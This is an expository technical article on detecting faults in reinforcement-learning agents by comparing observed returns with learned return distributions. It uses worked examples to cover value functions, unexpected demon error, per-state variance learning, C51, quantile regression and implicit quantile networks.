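# Predicted return distributions for detecting anomalies in reinforcement-learning agents

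## Returns, value functions and anomalies

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high total of a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, drones and vehicles, usually in a simulator or another controlled setting, and then use those controllers in conditions that differ slightly from training. For example, a sensor may drift, a motor may wear, or a load may be heavier than before. Anomaly detection for RL agents aims to notice such differences while the agent is running, early enough for a person or a backup controller to step in.

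One family of anomaly detectors compares an agent's predictions with what actually happens. Many RL agents already learn to estimate how much reward they will collect from the present moment on, and the same methods can estimate how much battery they will use or how much current their motors will draw. If the actual total falls well outside the predicted range, something may have changed. How reliable that inference is depends on which quantity the agent predicted and what it predicted about that quantity.

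### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that chooses actions. Everything it acts on is its environment, including the wheels and motors if it controls a robot. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which gives either one fixed action for each state or a probability for each possible action in that state.

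The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return at step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 on reaching the door. It travels for two steps and arrives on the third, so its rewards are −1, −1 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Working backwards gives the same number. The return is 10 just before the last step, −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 one step earlier, and −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 at the start. Each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later, and most algorithms for predicting returns use that recursion.

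### The value function

Nobody knows a return until the rewards have come in, and two runs from the same state can end with different totals. What an ordinary RL agent learns is the average. The value function is the expected return from a state,

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s],

where E stands for the mean over everything that could happen next, given that the agent starts in state s and keeps to its policy. It is a conditional mean, and both conditions matter: a different state or a different policy generally means a different number.

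*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) illustrates this with a microdrone that moves among four locations on a ring, L1 to L4, with a charging station at L4. The drone is equally likely to choose either direction, and a clockwise move uses 2% of the battery while a counterclockwise move uses 1%. One move in a hundred fails, which leaves the drone where it was and uses no energy. The quantity to predict is the average energy the drone will use between leaving L1 and its next charge.

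Here the "reward" is battery use, and γ is 1 everywhere except at L4, where it is 0, so that the sum stops at the charger. From L1 a counterclockwise move reaches the charger at once, while a clockwise move leads to L2. So

v(L1) = ½ × (1 + 0) + ½ × (2 + v(L2)),

and L2 and L3 have equations of the same kind. Solving all three gives 4.5% from L1, 6% from L2 and 4.5% from L3.

A value function for a signal other than the task reward is called a general value function, or GVF. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) trained 795 GVFs at once on a physical robot with 53 sensors, including sensors for battery voltage, motor current and motor temperature. Each GVF combined one sensor, one constant action (such as continuing to turn clockwise) and one of three discount factors. The discount factor sets the time scale. At γ = 0.8, with ten decisions a second,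 a prediction looks roughly half a second ahead. The robot learned all the predictions off-policy, meaning that it could learn about each policy without following it, from partly random driving. A laptop finished each round of updates in 45 milliseconds, and on test drives the predictions accounted for a substantial part of the variation in the real returns. Monitoring many physical quantities in parallel therefore takes little computation, at least with the simple linear predictors that White and colleagues used.

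### Learning the value from experience

The drone's three equations are easy to solve because the probabilities are on the page. An agent normally has no such list. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses experience instead, and after every step it adjusts the current estimate V:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)].

The quantity in square brackets is the TD error, and α is a small step size. Suppose the drone's estimates are 4 for L1 and 5 for L2, and it moves clockwise from L1. It has spent 2 and predicts spending 5 more, for a total of 7, so the estimate of 4 was 3 too low. With α = 0.1, the new estimate for L1 is 4.3. Training a prediction toward the observed reward plus the model's own next prediction is called bootstrapping. It lets the drone learn before the trip ends, but an error in the estimate for L2 also affects the estimate for L1.

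The TD error is unreliable as an alarm because it does not vanish once learning is complete. With exact values, a clockwise move from L1 gives an error of 2 + 6 − 4.5 = +3.5, and a counterclockwise move gives 1 + 0 − 4.5 = −3.5. The two average to zero, as they should, yet every successful departure from L1 produces an error of magnitude 3.5, even when nothing is wrong with the drone. Detectors that predict the next state instead of the return have the same problem. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a large prediction error may mean either a fault or only that normal behavior is hard to predict at that point.

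### The spread around the mean

The drone's total energy use from L1 is a random variable, meaning a number that depends on chance. Its probability distribution is the list of possible totals and their probabilities. For this drone, we can work out this list by following the possible routes.

| Battery used before the next charge | 1% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 13% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
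| Probability | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| Probability of this much or less | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The bottom row is the cumulative distribution function. Poupart (2025) writes it as Pr(Z ≤ z) in *Lecture 9*, a set of university course slides. This is the probability that the return Z is at most z. A quantile is the smallest total in the same row whose cumulative probability reaches a chosen probability. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is 1% of the battery, and the 0.95 quantile is 13%.

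Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the totals scatter. Here it is 21.75, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 4.7 percentage points, slightly more than the mean of 4.5. Ordinary TD learning learns only the mean. Distributional RL, the subject of the textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023), learns the whole distribution.

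### Anomalous compared with what?

An anomaly is a departure from a reference, and for a learned predictor the natural reference is a fixed policy running in the conditions that supplied the training data. Most definitions in the literature are close to this. Mittag and colleagues assume a fixed deployed policy and call a condition out-of-distribution when any part of the loop between agent and environment differs from the training setup. In robotics, *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) defines anomalies as "deviations from the nominal policy execution". Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the agent is acting in a familiar or an unfamiliar context. Because the reference depends on a fixed policy, the old predictor's reference no longer applies once engineers update that policy, even when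 the new policy is better.

Safety engineers often judge anomalies against another reference, the operational design domain, which is the written description of the conditions for which they claim the system is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared too seldom in training for the model to learn it. A monitor that defines normal by the training data could flag both. Flagging the European sign is a mistake if the operator wants to detect departures from the design domain, but useful if the operator wants to find inputs the model hasn't learned to handle.

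Things can go wrong at several points in the loop, and it helps to keep four kinds of fault apart.

A reward fault changes the signal that accumulates and nothing else. Zhang and colleagues give their drone a bad engine that, at each step, drains an extra 2% of the battery with probability one half. The routes stay the same and only the bill changes. (The word "reward" covers any monitored signal here, battery use included.)

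A policy fault changes which actions the agent chooses. In the same paper, the drone should move clockwise one time in ten, but a broken navigation system makes it do so nine times in ten. Each move still yields the correct reward, so checking moves individually would not detect the fault.

When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state leads to a different outcome. Müller and colleagues mention a self-driving car that has lost some of its braking power. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors, multiplies every movement of a simulated lunar lander by a constant factor, which has an effect similar to a change in mass or friction. It also includes a slow version that ramps up over 200 steps to imitate mechanical wear and is almost impossible to distinguish from normal running at its onset. A stuck actuator also counts as a change in dynamics,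 provided the log records the action the policy commanded rather than the one the machine carried out.

Corrupted observations change what the agent receives but not the environment itself. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a camera lens and stresses that, unlike random noise, it distorts frame after frame in the same way. The paper calls such corruptions "sensory" anomalies and changes in the environment's dynamics "semantic" anomalies. In a live system this separation does not last long, because an agent that acts on a corrupted observation soon reaches states it would not otherwise have reached.

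*Interactive System-wise Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses only two categories, anomalous reward and anomalous transition. If the battery level is part of the state, the leaky engine above is also a case of changed dynamics. Separating the four kinds is still useful for a detector that works with totals, because each affects the total differently, and some may barely affect it.

### Rare outcomes and poor ones

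An improbable total alone does not establish an anomaly, because a single return can be very weak evidence about whether the drone has a fault. A healthy drone sometimes happens to wander back and forth for a long time before it reaches the charger. According to its return distribution, about one healthy trip in a thousand from L1 uses 31% of the battery or more, so a drone that made a hundred trips from L1 a day would do this about every ten days. A faulty drone can also produce an ordinary total. If the same randomly wandering drone had the leaky engine, about a quarter of its trips from L1 would still use exactly 1% of the battery, the most common healthy total.

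An agent can perform poorly without any anomaly. A badly trained policy may consistently earn low returns, but a predictor trained on that policy will predict low returns too, so there is nothing to flag. A real anomaly can also leave the return unchanged or even raise it. For example, an unexpected tailwind would save a drone battery power. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous. They also set aside the case where the operator cares only about falling reward and can measure reward after deployment, because a statistical comparison of rewards from training and deployment already works well there.

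Deployed agents often have no reward signal, since computing one may take human supervision or costly external equipment. This affects every method based on returns. General value functions (GVFs) avoid part of the problem because they can predict signals other than reward. A delivery robot, for example, can log its battery drain and motor current even if nobody is scoring the deliveries. But the designer has to pick signals that a fault would disturb before knowing what the fault will be.

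A return-based detector has to judge how unusual the observed total is, given the prediction for that state and policy. Zhang and colleagues note that when the prediction is only a mean, it is not clear how to turn the difference between the two numbers into a decision. The drone's mean from L1 is 4.5%. Suppose it uses 13%, which is 8.5 points more. The value function doesn't show whether a healthy drone uses that much once in sixteen trips, as this one does, or once in a million.

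## Why the distance from an expected return is not enough

To estimate how improbable a return is from its distance to the expected return, a detector also needs a measure of how far healthy returns usually fall from their mean. This spread can differ greatly from one state to another.

Suppose a delivery robot has an expected return of −10 from both an empty corridor, where its returns have a standard deviation of 1, and a busy lobby, where people keep stepping in front of it and the standard deviation is 6. It then gets a return of −14 from each place. The error is 4 points both times, but that is 4 standard deviations below the mean for the corridor and only 0.67 for the lobby. If both distributions are normal, a healthy robot gets a return this low about once in 32,000 runs from the corridor and once in four runs from the lobby.

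No single cutoff on the distance works for both the lobby and the corridor. An alarm set at 4 points below the mean would go off on a quarter of healthy runs from the lobby. Raising the cutoff to 18 points, or three lobby standard deviations, would prevent these false alarms, but the alarm would then miss a return of −27 from the corridor, which is 17 standard deviations below the corridor's mean.

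Some alarms need only a fixed limit. If a drone must land when its battery reaches 20%, it doesn't matter how often healthy drones get that low. The limit guards against a flat battery, whether or not the drone has a fault.

### Dividing the error by its usual size

The cheapest repair is to divide each error by the size that errors normally have. White, Modayil and Sutton proposed a score of this kind in a 2014 workshop paper and named it unexpected demon error, or UDE. (A "demon" is their word for a program that learns one GVF.) White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, gives the formula:

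UDE = | δ̄ / (√var(δ) + ε) |

Here δ is the demon's TD error, δ̄ is a moving average of its recent values, var(δ) is its variance over the whole run so far, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each update takes only a few arithmetic operations, so a robot can keep a score for each of thousands of predictions.

The moving average stays near zero for the randomly wandering drone, because its errors of +3.5 and −3.5 on leaving L1 cancel over time. Across all four locations, the drone's errors have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If each new error gets a weight of 0.01, so that the average covers roughly the last hundred steps, a healthy drone's UDE stays below about 0.14 around 95% of the time. If the drone has the leaky engine, which drains an extra 1% per step on average, and the old predictions are kept, the average error rises to about +1 and the UDE to about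 0.46, well above its normal range.

White tried the score on an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot, with two demons. One predicted how soon the robot would bump into something if it drove forward, and the other predicted how much battery current it would draw if it rotated on the spot. After several minutes of learning, White paused the robot and put a five-pound weight in its cargo bay. The robot could still reach its commanded forward speed, but the weight increased the current. The battery demon's UDE rose sharply, while the other demon's barely changed. White had programmed the robot to practice whichever prediction had the higher UDE once that score passed 0.2, so it kept spinning until it had relearned its current draw, and then went back to driving around.

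This result is encouraging for fault detection, although White's aim was a robot that investigates surprises. White set the 0.2 threshold by trial and error for this robot and these predictions, and judged the experiment by how the robot's behavior changed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. White also explains that the score can fall while the cause is still present, either because the demon learns the new conditions or because large errors last long enough to inflate the variance. That is useful in a curious robot, but a monitor should keep signaling a fault that persists. An engineer could avoid the problem by freezing both the predictions and the variance after training. RLPark's *Tutorial*, an undated software demonstration, comes closer to an ordinary alarm by making the same model of robot beep when the variance of its TD error is larger than usual.

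The averaging weight matters too, because a shorter average reacts faster but is noisier. *Parameter Screening for Curious Reinforcement Learner Motivated by Unexpected Error* (Ady and Pilarski, 2017) varied eight settings of a simulated agent that sought out high UDE. Over 5,600 runs, the averaging weight had the second-largest effect on how much ordinary reward the agent collected. This result is about behavior and is only indirect evidence about detection, but it suggests that nobody should leave the weight at a default. *Investigating Curious Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ady and Pilarski) gives some support for dividing at all, since an agent that sought out raw absolute error was drawn to an action with purely random rewards.

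UDE has a more basic defect in the case of the corridor and the lobby, because it uses a single variance for the whole run. If the robot starts from the two places equally often, the pooled standard deviation of its returns is √((1 + 36)/2), or about 4.3. Dividing the 4-point shortfall by that gives a score of 0.93 in both places, so the distinction is lost again. Sherstan (2020), in *Representation and General Value Functions*, calls UDE a "stateless" measure for this reason and contrasts it with measures that depend on where the agent is.

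### A separate spread for every state

In *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) proposed that an agent use more GVFs to learn how far to trust its predictions in each state. They suggested three quantities: how often the agent has visited the state, the expected TD error, and the variance. In their example, a simulated robot on a 3-by-3 grid predicts the color of the wall in each direction, and the top wall keeps changing color. The robot spends much of its time in the upper left corner, where its expected squared error stays high for the top wall and low for the left wall, even though it has plenty of experience with both.

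The expected squared TD error is easy to learn, but it is the wrong scale for judging a whole return. When the drone leaves L2, its TD error is only +0.5 or −0.5, because the two neighboring locations have the same expected battery use. The total battery use from L2 varies far more, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. One trip in four from L2 goes straight to the charger through L1 and uses 2%, which is 4 points below the mean of 6%. Judged by the size of the one-step errors, this common trip would be 8 standard deviations from the mean.

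Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance of the Return*, showed how to get the right spread out of those same one-step errors. The gap between a return and its expected value is the TD error on the next step plus the discounted gap that remains afterwards:

Gₜ − v(Sₜ) = δₜ + γ(Gₜ₊₁ − v(Sₜ₊₁)).

Square both sides and take the mean. If the values are exact, the cross term averages to zero, because whatever happens on this step, the return from the next state still averages to that state's value. This leaves

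Var(s) = E[δₜ² + γ²Var(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s].

The equation has the same form as the one for the value function, with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ. So an agent can run two ordinary TD learners in series. The first learns the mean, and the second learns the variance, using the first's squared errors as rewards.

It works for the drone. The squared errors are 12.25 at L1, 0.25 at L2 and 6.25 at L3, which gives

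Var(L1) = 12.25 + ½Var(L2),

Var(L2) = 0.25 + ½Var(L1) + ½Var(L3),

Var(L3) = 6.25 + ½Var(L2).

The solutions are 21.75, 19 and 15.75, and the L1 value matches the one from the list of routes. L1 and L3 have the same mean, 4.5%, but different variances, so this small example contains a mild version of the corridor and the lobby.

An older method, which goes back to Matthew Sobel in 1982, estimates the variance by learning the mean of the squared return and subtracting the square of the mean return. The two estimates have to keep pace with each other. Sherstan and colleagues tested both methods on a chain of four states, with the learning rate for the mean set to ten times that of the other estimate. The older method's variances at first fell well below zero, which left no standard deviation to divide by, while the direct method approached the correct values smoothly. With equal learning rates,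 the two methods did about equally well. Sherstan and colleagues expect the difference to matter most when returns are large, as in helicopter control, where a crash may lose a million points, which becomes a trillion when squared.

Both kinds of method still need a decent estimate of the mean. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the values, the direct method tended to overestimate the variance. An alarm using that estimate would miss faults, because dividing by too large a number makes them look ordinary. The researchers' formal results also cover only agents that store a separate number for every state. For linear approximations, where learning about one state changes the estimates for others, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2016) had already proved convergence for a different set of variance-learning algorithms in *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go*.

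### An impossible return with zero error

With a mean and a standard deviation for each state, the detector can tell the corridor from the lobby, but it can still fail completely. Suppose a robot's return is either 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on whether it finds an elevator working. The mean and the standard deviation are both 5. If the robot gets a return of exactly 5, the error is zero, so the score is zero whatever we divide by, even though a healthy robot can never get this return. The two normal outcomes are each one standard deviation from the mean, so an alarm based on distance couldn't flag this run without also flagging every healthy one. Better estimates wouldn't help, because the mean and the standard deviation are already exact.

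The drone has the same property. A healthy trip from L1 can use 1%, 4%, 6% or 7% of the battery, and various larger amounts, but never 2%, 3%, 5% or 8%. With the leaky engine, about a quarter of the trips go straight to the charger, leak once on the way and use 3%. That total is impossible for a healthy drone, but it is only a third of a standard deviation below the mean. A detector with the full list of possible totals would catch it immediately, provided the battery gauge is accurate enough to distinguish 3% from 4%.

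Sherstan describes a milder case on a real robot arm. A person used a joystick to steer the arm through a series of positions, always turning left at one junction for about the first 4,200 time steps. After that, the person could turn either way. The arm's prediction of its shoulder position about a second ahead then tended to stay near the middle as it approached the junction, although the person always went left or right. UDE spiked when the turn began. Nothing was wrong with the arm, so those spikes would have been false alarms in a fault monitor.

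### When the mean is enough

The distance from the expected return is enough if healthy returns have the same spread and shape around the mean in every state. Each distance then corresponds to one probability, so a cutoff on the distance is also a cutoff on the probability. Engineers could set this cutoff from a log of healthy runs without modeling a distribution, but they would have to compare the states in the log to check that the spread is constant. If the spread varies but the shape does not, a mean and a variance for each state are enough.

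Averaging returns is a more widely useful solution. The average of n independent returns has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one return. For large n, the average is close to normally distributed for almost any distribution of individual returns. A single return of −14 from the lobby is weak evidence of an anomaly. But the average of 36 independent runs from the lobby has a standard deviation of 6/√36 = 1, so an average of −14 is as strong evidence as a single −14 from the corridor. Averaging also helps detect the leaky drone, whose mean battery use from L1 rises from 4.5% to 7.5%. After about 40 trips, its average would typically be four standard deviations above the expected 4.5%.

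Averaging delays detection. Forty trips may be too many for a fault that can bring the drone down, whereas a detector that treated 3% as impossible would need about four trips on average to detect it. Averaging also requires independent returns. Returns from consecutive steps of one run share most of their rewards, so a hundred of them may carry little more information than one. Finally, some faults don't change the average. For example, if every return of 0 or 10 became a 5, the average would still be 5.

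Another option is to give the predictor more information, which leaves less spread to model. Sherstan imagines an agent that goes through a left door one day and a right door the next, with its position reading −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Without a record of yesterday's door, the expected reading is 0, which never occurs. Adding yesterday's door to the state makes the prediction exactly right every day. This can work better than learning the distribution. A detector that used only each door's probability of one half would not flag two left doors in a row, but a prediction based on yesterday's door would be wrong by the full distance between the doors. This approach requires the missing information to be available, though, and the direction of the drone's next random move can't be known in advance.

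### What the shape adds, and what it costs

The mean and variance alone limit how probable a distant return can be, whatever the distribution's shape. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/16 of any distribution lies four or more standard deviations from its mean. For the corridor, this replaces the estimate of once in 32,000 runs with a limit of once in 16, which is a weak basis for an alarm. To get a tighter limit, the detector has to assume or learn the distribution's shape.

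Assuming a normal distribution can produce large errors. The drone's battery use is skewed. It can't fall below 1%, but it has a long tail of trips that use much more. A normal curve with the same mean and variance predicts negative battery use for about one trip in six. Suppose an engineer also uses that curve to set an alarm that should go off once in a million healthy trips. The threshold would be 26.7% of the battery, but three healthy trips in 1,024 exceed it. At a hundred trips a day from L1, the engineer would expect one false alarm in 27 years and would get one every three or four days.

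The full return distribution contains the skew, the tail and the gaps between possible totals, and there are several ways to turn it into a score. But some observations remain uninformative even if the detector has the exact distribution. For example, a −14 from the lobby is still ordinary. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that a single observation is less informative when the probability is widely spread.

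The main drawback of predicting the whole distribution is the amount of data it needs, especially for rare outcomes. A thousand trips from L1 are enough to estimate the drone's mean battery use to within about 0.15 percentage points. On average, about one of those trips will use 31% or more, and there is a 38% chance that none will. Estimating the frequency of such trips to within about 10% by counting them would take around 100,000 trips from L1 alone. Sherstan warns that models of the whole distribution are not always practical.

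Bootstrapping can reduce the amount of training data needed. The drone's lowest-return trips consist of an unusually large number of ordinary moves, so a method that learns one step at a time can estimate their probability from moves it has seen thousands of times. Bootstrapping doesn't help with a rare event that happens in a single step. If one healthy flight in ten thousand meets a violent gust, and no gust occurred during training, the learned distribution won't account for it, and the first healthy drone to meet one will probably set off the alarm.

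## How C51 and quantile regression learn return distributions

The recursion that TD learning uses for average returns also holds for whole return distributions, and most distributional RL methods use it. They differ mainly in how they represent a distribution with a limited set of numbers, which affects which anomalies a detector can later find.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation as

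Z(x, a) =ᴰ R(x, a) + γZ(X′, A′).

Z(x, a) is the random return after the agent takes action a in state x, R(x, a) is the next reward, and X′ and A′ are the next state and action. The equation means that this return has the same distribution as the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state and action. The small D stands for "in distribution," so the two sides have the same possible values with the same probabilities but can differ on any particular run. On the right-hand side, the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows them can all be random.

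For the randomly wandering drone, the equation computes one location's list of totals from another's. From L2, the drone can use 2%, 4%, 5%, 7% and so on, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and so on. A clockwise move from L1 uses 2% and leads to L2, so we add 2 to each of those totals. We also halve their probabilities, because the drone makes that move half the time. This gives 4%, 6%, 7% and 9%, with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The other half of the time, the drone moves counterclockwise and reaches the charger using 1%, so we include a total of 1% with probability 1/2. The result is the list of totals for L1 from the first section.

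A learning agent doesn't have the list for L2 either. It starts with a guess for every state and improves all the guesses together by applying the equation repeatedly.

### Fixed policies and changing ones

Bellemare and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy this process converges to the correct distributions from any starting guess. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance that probability has to move along the return axis to turn one distribution into the other. For example, the distance between a guaranteed return of 3 and a guaranteed return of 5 is 2.

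Each round of updates multiplies the largest distance, over all states and actions, by γ or less. Multiplying the next returns by γ brings two distributions closer by that factor. Adding the same reward to both leaves the distance unchanged, and mixing several next states can't make it larger than the largest distance among them. Mathematicians call an operation of this kind a contraction. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the initial error to less than a tenth. (The drone's γ is 1 until it reaches the charger. In that case the initial guess loses its influence because every trip eventually ends.)

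The guarantee fails while the agent is still improving its policy. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between an action with zero reward and a gamble with a reward of 1.01 or −0.99, each equally likely. The gamble is slightly better on average, so the best policy takes it, and the correct return distribution for the previous state has two peaks, near 1 and −1. If the agent's estimate for the gamble is too low by 0.02, at 0.99 or −1.01, the agent will prefer the action with zero reward. The next update then replaces the previous state's two peaks with a single spike at 0, so an error of 0.02 becomes an error of 1. If the two actions have exactly the same mean, the predicted distribution can alternate between the two shapes forever, even though its mean stays correct.

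A monitor normally uses a fixed policy as its reference, so it can benefit from the guarantee. But the example suggests that a distribution the agent learned while its policy was changing may have the wrong shape even if its mean is right. To correct the shape, an engineer can freeze the policy and keep training only the distribution until it stops changing.

### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

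Bellemare and colleagues built the C51 algorithm on the equation. It represents a distribution by probabilities on a fixed set of return values, called atoms, evenly spaced between a lowest and a highest return that the designer chooses. They tried different numbers of atoms on five Atari games and found that more atoms gave better play. They settled on 51 atoms from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart. For each action, the network outputs 51 numbers, and the softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that add up to 1.

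The network learns from single transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each transition, C51 takes the distribution that a slightly older copy of the network predicts for the next state and next action. An agent that is improving its policy uses the next action with the highest mean, but a detector should use the action its fixed policy chooses. C51 then multiplies every atom by γ, which shrinks the distribution toward zero, and adds the reward, which shifts it.

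After this, most of the probability lies between the atoms, where the network can't represent it. So C51 uses a step called projection, which splits each piece of probability between the two nearest atoms and gives more to the nearer one. Suppose there are only three atoms, at 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at the next state. The reward is 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Atom | Probability | New position | Share given to 0 | Share given to 5 | Share given to 10 |
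|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The new position 1 is one fifth of the way from atom 0 to atom 5, so atom 0 gets four fifths of its probability. The projection leaves the mean at 5.95. But it raises the variance from 9.92 to 11.85, because it moves probability outward from the new positions to the atoms on either side.

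This extra variance builds up because each prediction serves as the target for the one before it. With atoms 0.4 apart, one projection adds at most 0.04 to the variance. Over a long run with γ = 0.99, these additions can total about 2, so a return that never varies could appear to have a standard deviation of up to 1.4. Bellemare and colleagues saw something like this in Atari games. The games were deterministic, but the learned distributions were often close to a normal curve rather than concentrated on one or two values, and the researchers suspected that the atoms were the cause. A detector that relies on such a distribution will tend to miss anomalies, since an unusual return looks more ordinary when the predicted spread is too wide.

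The last step moves the network's prediction toward the projected target. If the target gives atom i the probability mᵢ and the network predicts pᵢ, the loss is the cross-entropy,

−Σ mᵢ log pᵢ,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. A single transition contains only one next state, so its target usually leaves out part of the randomness. The network recovers that part by averaging over many transitions. When the drone leaves L1, half of the targets put all their probability on 1%, and the other half are copies of the L2 list with 2 added. The prediction with the lowest average loss is an equal mixture of the two, which is what the equation requires.

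The learned spread also includes uncertainty from anything the agent can't see. In Pong, the exact moment a reward arrives depends on the game's internal registers, which are not visible on the screen. C51 learned a distribution with two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. Because its input didn't include past rewards, it kept some probability on the first peak even after the point had been scored. A monitor with access to the score could rule out that peak.

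### Quantile regression: fixed probabilities, learned returns

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed C51's arrangement. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, gives each of N return values the same probability, 1/N, and learns where those values lie. Each one estimates the quantile at a fixed probability level, and the levels are the midpoints of N equal intervals between 0 and 1:

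τᵢ = (2i − 1) / 2N.

With N = 10, the levels are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Dabney and colleagues proved that using these midpoints minimizes the Wasserstein distance between N equally likely values and the full distribution. For the drone at L1, the ten correct values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 6, 9 and 13. These values preserve the concentration at 1% and the empty gap between 1% and 4%, but they cut off the long tail, so their mean is 4.3 instead of 4.5 and their standard deviation is 4.0 instead of 4.7.

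To learn a quantile, the network needs a loss that the quantile minimizes. The mean minimizes squared error, so quantile regression uses a loss that weights estimates that are too low differently from those that are too high. If the observed value is above the estimate by an amount u, the loss is τu. If it is below the estimate by u, the loss is (1 − τ)u. At τ = 0.9, the loss for an estimate that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount.

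The reason this works is a simple balance. Raising the estimate slightly saves τ per unit for every observation above it and costs 1 − τ per unit for every observation below it. The two effects cancel when

τ × (share above) = (1 − τ) × (share below),

and since the two shares add up to 1, the share below must be τ. That is the definition of the quantile at level τ.

In the simplest version of the update, each observation above the estimate raises it by ατ, and each observation below lowers it by α(1 − τ), where α is the step size. Suppose the drone's estimate for the 0.9 level is 8%. About 81% of healthy trips use less than this, so the estimate rises by 0.0875α per trip on average. Just below 10%, the estimate still rises, since 87.5% of trips use less. Just above 10%, it falls, since 90.6% of trips use less. It therefore settles at 10%, the correct value. The size of a miss has no effect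 in this version, so a trip that uses 60% of the battery raises the estimate by the same amount as one that uses 12%.

The network also normally bootstraps. It multiplies the N values predicted for the next state by γ, adds the reward, and compares each result with each of its N current estimates. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles for Atari, which requires 40,000 comparisons per transition. The estimates can take any value, so QR-DQN needs neither a projection onto atoms nor a preset range. The researchers proved that the updates are also a contraction for a fixed policy. The values they converge to generally only approximate the true quantiles, because the targets are built from N values for each next state.

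### How the Huber loss can fill a gap

The gradient of the quantile loss doesn't shrink as an estimate approaches its target, which can make neural network training less smooth. Dabney and colleagues therefore tried the quantile Huber loss, which uses squared error for errors smaller than a threshold κ and the ordinary quantile loss for larger ones, keeping the weights τ and 1 − τ in both cases. Agents trained with κ = 1 reached a median score of 211% of human performance over 57 Atari games, compared with 199% for agents trained with the ordinary quantile loss.

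The strict quantile loss may be safer for a detector than the Huber variant with κ = 1. Suppose the return is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct quantile is 0 for every level below one half and 1 for every level above it. But no error is larger than κ, so the Huber variant uses only weighted squared errors. Its loss at level τ is smallest when the estimate θ satisfies τ(1 − θ) = (1 − τ)θ, which gives θ = τ. The learned values therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an impossible return of 0.5 would appear to be in the middle of a continuous range.

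The effect depends on the units of the reward. If the two possible returns are 0 and 10, as for the robot with the unreliable elevator, the learned values stay within 1 of those outcomes and the gap between them remains. An engineer who wants to detect impossible returns should therefore use the strict loss or choose a κ that is small compared with the gaps that matter. *Flow Models for Unbounded and Geometry-Aware Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Alami C., Kaddah and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that the Huber loss removes the guarantees about the learned distribution. It cites an observation by Sami Jullien and others that such distributions quickly collapse toward their mean.

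Researchers have proposed fixes for this and for a smaller defect in QR-DQN, which doesn't force its estimates to increase with the quantile level. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions networks that enforce this order and a method by Jullien and colleagues that learns quantiles together with expectiles, the values that minimize a weighted squared error. Their method provably converges to the true distribution as the number of levels approaches infinity.

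### IQN: any probability level on request

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed list of quantile levels. Their network, IQN, receives a level τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the return at that level. During training, the algorithm draws random levels for the current state and for the next state, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair. In Atari games, drawing eight levels for each state was enough to get most of the benefit.

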